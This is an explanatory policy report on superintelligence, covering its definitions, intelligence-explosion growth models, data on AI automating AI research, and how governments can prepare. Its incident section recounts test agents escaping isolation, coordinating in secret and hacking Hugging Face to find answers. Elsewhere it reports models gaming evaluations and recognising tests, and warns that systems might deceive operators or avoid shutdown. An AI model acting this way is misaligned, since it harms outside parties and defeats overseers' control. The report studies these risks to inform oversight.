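# Superintelligence: what policymakers need to understand and how governments can prepare

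## Superintelligence and what preparing a government means

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all intellectual domains. No company says it has built such a system, but several are working towards one. On 30 November 2026, the heads of two of the leading developers called for restraint within hours of each other. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for laws that would slow the most advanced work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, co-signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. How a government should respond depends first on what the term "superintelligence" covers.

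### What the word means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its usual meaning. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009) described a machine that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain", including creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book learning. His 2014 book of the same name softened "every" to "virtually all". Bostrom thinks machines could reach this level because an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one, machines may have better architectures and learning algorithms, and a copy of a machine mind starts with everything the original had learned.

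Wilks (2019), a computer scientist critical of Bostrom, explained that the definition of superintelligence must mention many domains because computers have long beaten people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky grades machine performance within a single class of problems, from subhuman up to "strongly superhuman" (better than all humans by a significant margin) and finally "optimal" (no improvement is possible). A superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The "optimal" grade covers cases like noughts and crosses, where even perfect play cannot beat a competent human.

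Mathematics in 2026 is a good test of the distinction. In November Claude, working with a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, wrote that the result had thrown the mathematical world into disarray. One proof does not settle where AI belongs on Yudkowsky's scale, but on this problem AI did what no human had managed. This is still not superintelligence, because the achievement is limited to one field. Results in that field are also unusually easy to check. The proof was written in a formal language that lets a computer check every step, so people could confirm a result they had been unable to find. No such check exists for a military plan or for an assurance that an AI system is safe.

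Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It usually means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions vary a good deal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) sets the threshold at performing the broad majority of economically valuable cognitive tasks, including AI research, at or above a skilled human level. It also records Altman's view that AGI is "not a super useful term". For officials, the main difference between AGI and superintelligence is whether people can check the system's work. A skilled person can review the work of a system about as capable as they are, but nobody can review a superintelligence's work except where a mechanical check exists.

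Official American usage now blurs all these distinctions. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. A federal document about "super intelligence" may therefore be about an ordinary chatbot.

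### How developers make these systems, and why control is hard

Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time and the companies that build them. Developers first train a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and code. After each error, a procedure adjusts the weights slightly. Anyone who copies the weights and has the machines to run them has the model. In post-training, developers refine the model on particular tasks, reward good results, and let it use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a growing share of recent improvement comes from post-training, though larger initial training runs still help.

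Training and running AI takes compute, meaning specialised chips and data centres. Compute interests governments because it is physical, expensive and concentrated in few places. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal writes that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI chip cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. Many leaders of frontier companies rely on scaling laws, the observation that performance rises at predictable rates with model size, data and compute. Segal writes that superintelligence could be three to five years away if those laws continue to hold, but that this is not a given.

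In conventional software, a programmer specifies what should happen in each case, and an inspector can read the code. The developer of a trained model chooses data and rewards, and the model's behaviour emerges from billions of weights whose meaning no one can read directly. Training tends to reinforce whatever behaviour scores well, so a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to solve the problems or to exploit flaws in the tests. The developer cannot tell which from the score alone. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations and to recognise when they are being evaluated. Alignment is the effort to make a system's aims and behaviour match what people intend, and current methods are imperfect.

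Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human interests and people cannot stop or correct them. Poor alignment could cause it without anyone intending it. Speakers at a Federation of American Scientists meeting warned that a system trained to achieve goals might deceive its operators or avoid shutdown if that helped achieve them, and that the failure might be a long pattern of behaviour rather than a single visible error. Accounts differ on how quickly this could happen. Bostrom described an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself to radical superintelligence within weeks or hours. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts a gradual process, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions. Preparing for a fast loss requires the means to shut systems down at once, while preparing for a gradual one requires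 years of monitoring.

Amodei thinks the outcome depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Altman and his co-author Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, are less sure that good alignment would be enough. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their argument that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". These men know the technology better than almost any outsider, but they also have a commercial interest in it.

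### Where capabilities stand in December 2026

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence, could reliably complete certain programming jobs that take a person about half an hour. Now, in December, the leading agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Altman said in September that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", in an interview published as Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), soon after OpenAI agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company. The February assessment also called capabilities "jagged" and listed weaknesses including counting the items in a picture, spatial reasoning, and recovering from simple mistakes during long jobs. That list may already be as outdated as the half-hour figure, but the general unevenness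 is one more reason not to treat a triumph in mathematics as a sign of superintelligence.

AI companies have stronger models than the ones they release. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese weekly news summary. Companies also use new models for their own research and engineering, often before the public can use them, a practice known as internal deployment. Landymore reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. A ministry that judges AI by the products its staff can buy will therefore underestimate the most capable models, without knowing by how much.

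### The four tasks of preparation

Preparing a government means ensuring that it can see what is happening, has the legal authority to act, can respond to emergencies, and can adapt institutions and the economy. The cryptography disclosure has been harmless so far, but it is relevant to all four.

The US government learned of the weaknesses because the companies told it. Outsiders still cannot check the claim, since neither company has named the affected methods. Governments depend on frontier companies more generally. Segal observes that the ability to build new models and the insight into their strengths and weaknesses are found mainly in those companies. Funding is part of the reason, as the US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research and development in fiscal 2025, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. To assess models for itself,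 a government needs its own staff who can test them, secure channels through which companies report problems, and agreed warning signs. The Federation of American Scientists suggests basing these signs on what a system can do, such as automating a large part of research and development or working alone for long periods, rather than on academic test scores.

To act on a danger, officials need legal powers that a court is likely to uphold, such as the power to demand information, send inspectors, or delay a release or a training run. OpenAI and Anthropic consulted the government about what to publish and when, but where the law does not require companies to report to the government, officials have to rely on the next company to do so voluntarily. Amodei proposes to write several duties into statute: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside the companies, limits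 on how fast AI can improve AI, and a set pace for frontier development as a whole. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of this proposal voluntarily, which means it could also stop.

Emergencies leave little time to work out who is in charge. If the companies had found an attack already in use, someone would have had to decide within hours which networks to protect and whom to warn. The Federation of American Scientists judged in January 2026 that the United States had not yet developed robust contingency plans for advanced AI. It suggested regular exercises on misuse, loss of control and military escalation, and a coordinating centre partly modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center, which pools intelligence across agencies. The proposed centre would ensure that agencies share what they know and have rehearsed together, but it would not direct AI development.

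Adaptation is the slowest of the four, and a country needs it even if nothing goes wrong. FORSMILE reports that the two companies had expected to move their own systems to newer encryption several years from now but now plan to do it by the first half of 2027, and US agencies are urging everyone else to hurry as well. Hospitals, banks and town councils will find the move harder than two rich technology firms do. If AI takes over much paid intellectual work, a state that raises most of its revenue from wages and ties benefits to employment will also need other tax and benefit arrangements, which take years to design and legislate.

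### Acting early and acting late

Officials will have to make many of these decisions before the evidence is complete. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma." Better research can only partly solve it. The most convincing proof that people can lose control of an advanced system would be an actual loss of control. And when models can distinguish a test from real use, passing the test is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, and dangerous abilities may go unnoticed until after release.

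Acting too early can do harm. A government can entrench measures that do not work. For instance, a rule that identifies dangerous models only by the compute used in their initial training misses improvement that comes from post-training, and by the time this is obvious, companies and regulators have built their routines around the rule. Restrictions can also delay medical and scientific benefits. Amodei wants development to slow but rejects a halt, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would reach superintelligence first. Some researchers regard AI as a "normal technology" like electricity, which will spread slowly enough to leave time to adjust. If they are right, sweeping early controls would be mostly unnecessary.

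The harm from acting late is harder to estimate and may be much larger. Legislatures can repeal a bad rule, though slowly. They may have no way to reverse a loss of control, or to recall stolen model weights once copies are circulating. Preparation also takes time. If a statute takes two years and a competent testing office takes three, a government that waits for conclusive evidence will be unready for several years after the evidence arrives. Segal's optimistic timeline for superintelligence is hardly longer than that.

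Governments can begin with steps that are worth taking under almost any forecast. In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry, research and civil society met in the US Capitol. They disagreed about when AGI might come and whether the term made sense, but largely agreed on such "no-regrets" measures: planning, exercises, technical staff and better information. The Federation of American Scientists organised the meeting with money from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so the agreement should not be treated as a survey of expert opinion. The case for these measures does not depend on that agreement, because a government that can test models and has rehearsed a crisis loses little if progress stalls. The same reasoning does not extend to drastic measures, such as stopping a training run. For those, a government or company can make an if-then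 commitment, a promise to take set measures if a stated danger threshold is crossed. This allows the response to be debated before an emergency, but it works only if someone can tell when the threshold has been crossed.

### The kinds of evidence

The evidence available to decision-makers varies in strength. Theoretical models of AI-driven research show what follows from stated assumptions, and they are only as good as their inputs. Company data and incident reports concern real systems, but the companies select much of what outsiders see. Surveys are a weak guide to the future because experts disagree widely, but a fair guide to what experts, politicians and voters believe. Crisis games can expose missing plans, but they involve few players and invented emergencies. Assessments of government capabilities and the record of laws and orders from 2025 and 2026 are stronger evidence because they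 concern institutions that exist. Strategic analysis of whether to race or hold back is mostly argument, and much of it depends on guesses about what rival states would do. Technical studies of verification, which means checking that a company or state is keeping to an agreed limit without having to trust it, can establish whether a method works in a trial, but it is harder to show that the method would withstand a determined cheat.

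## Theory: how AI research by AI could speed up progress

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Researchers who have since modeled the idea mathematically are less certain. In their models, the outcome depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than improvements become harder to find. The most prominent recent treatment is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026). Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped found modern AI, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, and concludes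 from evidence it calls preliminary that one is possible.

### The feedback loop

Once AI can do an expert researcher's job, a company can run as many AI researchers as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a model uses around 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems. Even the low end, 2 million, is far more than the thousands of researchers that frontier companies employ.

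This workforce then improves AI software, meaning the data, algorithms and code that go into a model. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, who improve the software again. Older technologies had similar loops, with better chips running better tools for designing the next chips, but people did most of the work. In AI research, people's share of the work is shrinking. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26 percent of its R&D with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

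Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can put an improved model to work almost at once, while new chips and factories take years. Loops through hardware would be slower but perhaps more dependable. In *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives subjective estimates of the chance that each loop sustains acceleration: about 50 percent for software alone, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for making more chips.

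### The growth law

Let S stand for the level of AI software and L for the amount of research labour working on it. Economists have long described innovation with an equation of this form, where c is a constant:

dS/dt = c · L^λ · S^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the progress, and below 1 they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as software gets better. Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate:

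growth rate = c · L^λ / S^β

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire, and the rising S^β holds growth back. Full automation changes this because L then grows with S. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Writing L = kS, where k is another constant, and substituting gives:

growth rate ∝ S^(λ−β)

The returns to research effort, r, is the ratio λ/β. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. If r is greater than 1, every improvement in software raises the growth rate, so progress speeds up. Progress continues at a steady rate if r equals 1 and slows down if r is less than 1.

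The assumption that L = kS is easiest to justify when S measures how efficiently a given model runs. If S instead measures how capable the best model is, Chan and colleagues have to assume that a model twice as capable is equivalent to twice as many researchers, which they admit is questionable.

Chan and colleagues base their values of r on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which compares growth in the number of research papers with growth in software efficiency. Its central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. Chan and colleagues average the underlying values and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, the growth rate rises as S to the power 0.39, so each doubling of software makes progress 31 percent faster, and the next doubling takes about 76 percent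 as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, the recent pace. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The 1.5-year figure is less certain than the estimates of r behind it because it also depends on a λ of 1.40. That value means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which is odd because Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the things that slow research. Other versions of the model usually cap λ at 1. With λ = 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

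The calculation is also cautious because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump in speed when millions of AI researchers begin work. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes a jump of between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. It estimates about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. The paper says guesswork strongly influences these results.

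### What an 18-month delay would cost

Suppose a law takes effect 18 months after it passes, and AI takes over all AI research on the day it passes. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, ten doublings fit into those 18 months. At today's pace, ten doublings would take 45 months, so about 3.8 years' worth of software progress would happen before the law took effect. An eleventh doubling would finish almost exactly as the law takes effect, and counting it brings the total to 4.1 years.

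Most of this progress comes late. In the model, only about 11 months' worth happens in the first nine months, so if a law took effect after nine months instead of 18, less than a quarter as much progress would happen before it did.

The example assumes that r stays constant, that compute does not grow, and that nothing else slows progress. The result is very sensitive to the inputs. With λ = 1 and the same r, the law misses about 2.4 years' worth of progress. With r at exactly 1, it misses 18 months' worth, as it would today. At about 19 months the original equations produce infinite progress, which is impossible, so the last few weeks of the calculation are the least believable. The timing assumption also matters, because a legislature that acts before full automation misses less progress. This is a reason to pass the law early, as an if-then commitment.

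### What could slow the loop

The model already includes diminishing returns as β, so the doubt is whether the estimates of r are right. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has required more and more researchers. Ho and Whitfill's 90 percent ranges are wide: 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. Only the range for language models is entirely above 1. Counting papers also misses ideas that come from neighbouring fields. Language models depend on a technique called residual connections, which owes a lot to computer vision. The data also come from years in which compute grew very fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from bigger machines. That would make the true r lower once compute stops growing.

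Limited compute is the friction most likely to overturn the result. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. If the AI workforce grows a thousandfold while the stock of chips stays the same, many of the new researchers may have little compute for experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input. In a simple model with compute fixed, extra labour acts only through the remaining third, which divides r by three and puts all their estimates of r below 1. Applying this correction to the 18-month example cuts the missed progress from about four years' worth to about one.

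Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on company spending to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily labour can replace compute in research. Good researchers can make up for scarce chips if the elasticity is above 1, but scarce chips eventually limit progress if it is below 1. They gathered wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024, and measured how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If research depends on total compute, their estimate is 2.58, and an intelligence explosion is possible. If it depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, the estimate is about zero, and adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

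So the answer depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work in very large models, and these data cannot settle that question. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that it equalled a third of training compute at every company in every year, and they warn that this could badly distort the second estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with about 90 percent of R&D compute going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

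Even if compute is a real bottleneck, software progress might speed up a lot before compute limits it. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula in which compute and labour are mild complements, meaning that each is worth less without the other. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster.

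Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. Companies have partly got around this by letting models attempt problems with checkable answers and learn from the results. The method suits AI research, where a model can change some code, measure the effect and keep what works. It suits biology less, where feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments. A data shortage might therefore still allow AI to keep improving AI, but the resulting systems would be far ahead of people in mathematics and programming and much less so in medicine.

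Tasks that AI cannot do may also limit how fast research advances. If AI handles 95 percent of research and people do the rest, progress eventually depends on how fast people finish their part. This limit is missing from standard models, which assume that enough weak researchers are equal to one brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that, under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

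Tadepalli's own model has two conditions. AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and the compute it needs per task must fall enough for a fixed stock of chips to cover more and more tasks. Each condition has its own version of r. For the first, r is 3.45, well above 1, partly because each doubling in the length of task that AI can complete would automate about 60 percent of the remaining human work. For the second, r is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of 200,000 simulated combinations of inputs.

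Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments. The more useful result is that knowing how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Frontier companies could supply much of that information, and a government could require them to. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion for the wider economy: bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough.

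Some steps take time however many researchers a company has. Frontier training runs, for example, can last three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop the "generation time". If that time cannot fall below some minimum, progress can still accelerate, but it cannot become infinite by a fixed date, contrary to the simple growth law. Ord thinks a likely path is acceleration as AI takes over research from people, then very fast but steady exponential growth at machine speed, then a plateau.

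In the 18-month example, the tenth doubling takes about 12 days. If training runs take three months, each new model would have to be many times better than the last, or companies would have to keep improving existing models without retraining them. Chan and colleagues mention the second option but do not know how far it can go. Standard models also assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are, which Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls implausible. Its author still expects that automating R&D will probably produce a technological explosion.

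Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times. He also shows that no one can tell from growth figures over a limited period whether progress will explode, so officials should not expect a single reliable warning sign.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each one-point gain on a general index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. One point is about the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out at 9 percent per point since February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high. On these figures, the loop is not yet self-sustaining. But 9 percent is an average over a period in which the effect was probably rising, so it may understate the effect of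 the latest models.

### Whether AI will spread slowly

Another objection comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the best-known proponents of the "normal technology" view. They argue that inventing a method, building products with it and reorganising work around those products are separate steps, and that the later ones depend on how quickly people and institutions can change. Factories, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines.

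There is evidence for this view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* predicts that AI will become reliable at many tasks without suddenly transforming whole fields. Politics can also slow progress. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

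However, the feedback loop runs on internal deployment, so it does not need customers, and the model only has to be good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues build this into their theory by separating "narrow" capabilities, which improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while the wider economy barely changes, so office workers might see nothing unusual for some time.

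Slow adoption can also make some dangers worse. A virus spreads by itself, whereas a vaccine has to be manufactured, distributed and injected into each person. Even if AI speeds up the design of both, the virus could spread faster than people can be vaccinated. And while a powerful model stays with the company or state that built it, nobody else can use it to counter that owner's power. The slow-diffusion argument is therefore fairly convincing on jobs and economic growth, where officials may have years to adjust, but much less reassuring on cyberattacks, biological weapons or concentrated power, which a few users are enough to bring about.

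### Which decisions can wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to produce "a century in a decade" of technological progress. Total human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while they estimate that AI cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive work. Once AI research effort matches human research effort, the combined total will start to grow at roughly the AI rate. They expect some fields, such as mathematics, to advance faster than others, such as drug development.

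One thought experiment compresses the years from 1925 to 2025 into a single decade to show what faster progress would mean for governments. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Technology speeds up, but people do not think faster and official procedures take as long as before. During the Covid pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on the first vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because the rules require 15 days' notice.

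Some people who expect superintelligence hope to make AI safe first and then let it solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some decisions. A decision can wait if the problem it addresses will arise only after trustworthy AI advice exists, and if no good option disappears in the meantime. Designing a defence against a weapon not yet invented may meet both conditions, but creating an agency able to buy and distribute the defence probably does not, because institutions take years to build.

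Governments can also lose the chance to act because early choices set precedents. The first rules on the legal status of AI systems, or on who owns resources in space, may be very hard to change once companies and states rely on them. Rival states or companies might agree to share power while each fears that the other could win, but one that is clearly ahead has little reason to agree. Governments also have to decide in advance who will have access to advanced AI advice, and remove rules that needlessly prevent officials from using it. If they wait until they urgently need the advice, the companies that own the models will have it first.

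Acting too early is a risk here too, since a poor precedent lasts as long as a good one. The deferral test also depends on trustworthy AI advice, which nobody can yet guarantee. Chan and colleagues would prepare measures now, such as emergency plans for sudden labour market disruption and legal limits on governments' own use of advanced AI, and activate them as evidence emerges.

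## Company data and incidents: what governments can already observe

Forecasts of AI-driven research depend on how much of the work AI already does and how much faster that makes it. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of the work AI does. Speed is harder to measure, and the most thorough attempt comes from an outside evaluator that spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Governments can also learn from several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents did things nobody had asked them to do.

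### How much of the research AI does

Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI, which the company tracks, rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The measure excludes rejected drafts, but it counts a routine fix the same way as a new training method. Anthropic's other main figure covers research as well as programming. In August, AI completed 26 percent of the company's R&D with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent in March. That figure depends heavily on what the company counts as a piece of work and how much human help it still considers "high-level". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents AI's share of R&D as one of three things the public should be able to follow, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides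 its compute.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, first measured how long its research agents ran. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misread this as more than three days of research output per human day. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* more accurately describes the number as reflecting how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

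Success rates are more useful. In a November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

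OpenAI's September report measured success up to July using an AI classifier, which estimated how long a person would have needed for each task and judged whether the agent had succeeded. The success rates therefore depend on one AI system's assessment of another. They also exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes, so they cover the tasks whose results are easiest to check. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

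### Why automation and speed can differ

AI can do most of the coding without speeding up research very much. Suppose coding takes 40 percent of a project's time. If AI cut that to zero and everything else took as long as before, the project would finish only about 1.7 times as fast. OpenAI expects such bottlenecks. In August, high-level planning was still a tiny part of what its agents produced. Experiments per researcher were at a record high that month, but the company's compute had also grown, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to agents.

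The figures can also be too low. Researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, so the success rate could stay flat despite real progress. An agent that fails to finish a task may still save someone an hour. The figures go out of date quickly. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October.

Companies also choose what to release. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect companies to advertise strong test results and perhaps omit weak ones. If lawmakers begin to treat rapid automation as a reason to regulate, companies will have a motive to play down strong results too.

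The best outside check so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

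This estimate rests mainly on growth in the models' scores on Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The roughly twofold speed-up is far below the tenfold speed-up in Chan and colleagues' growth model.

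Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated reason, that the information could help other developers, is plausible, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the conclusion.

METR's access revealed one useful discrepancy. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version was more tentative, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic called a figure above two plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

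A gap that small can matter when safety measures depend on a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An if-then commitment offers little protection if only the company that made it judges whether the condition has been met.

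### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. Instead they exchanged messages, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

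OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline in which the company missed several chances to intervene. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the people who later ran the incident response did not grasp its importance. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, which OpenAI repaired before resuming testing. By 8 July the agents were back online, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

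Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July. It did not yet know which model was behind it, as the programmer Simon Willison notes in his account. OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true but flattering, since the alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. About eight weeks passed between the first sighting by OpenAI staff and the company's disclosure. The full technical report followed on 26 August.

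The known harm was modest. The agents obtained some private data and a large number of credentials from Hugging Face, and copied private test material into a public dataset. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and a user's account at another service. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it intended to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

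The agents gained nothing from the attack. Many already had the right answer to their task, but they had read about the test online and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do. The test also gave them no good way to stop. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

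OpenAI has since tightened its emergency procedure. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

In August, OpenAI limited work on its Astra models because of their possible hacking abilities. The computing power allocated to them for reinforcement learning fell by a further 59 percent in a week, but researchers moved computing power to other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. A government that restricts one dangerous model should expect the company to use the freed chips for something else.

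### Anthropic's website incidents and OpenAI's shelved model

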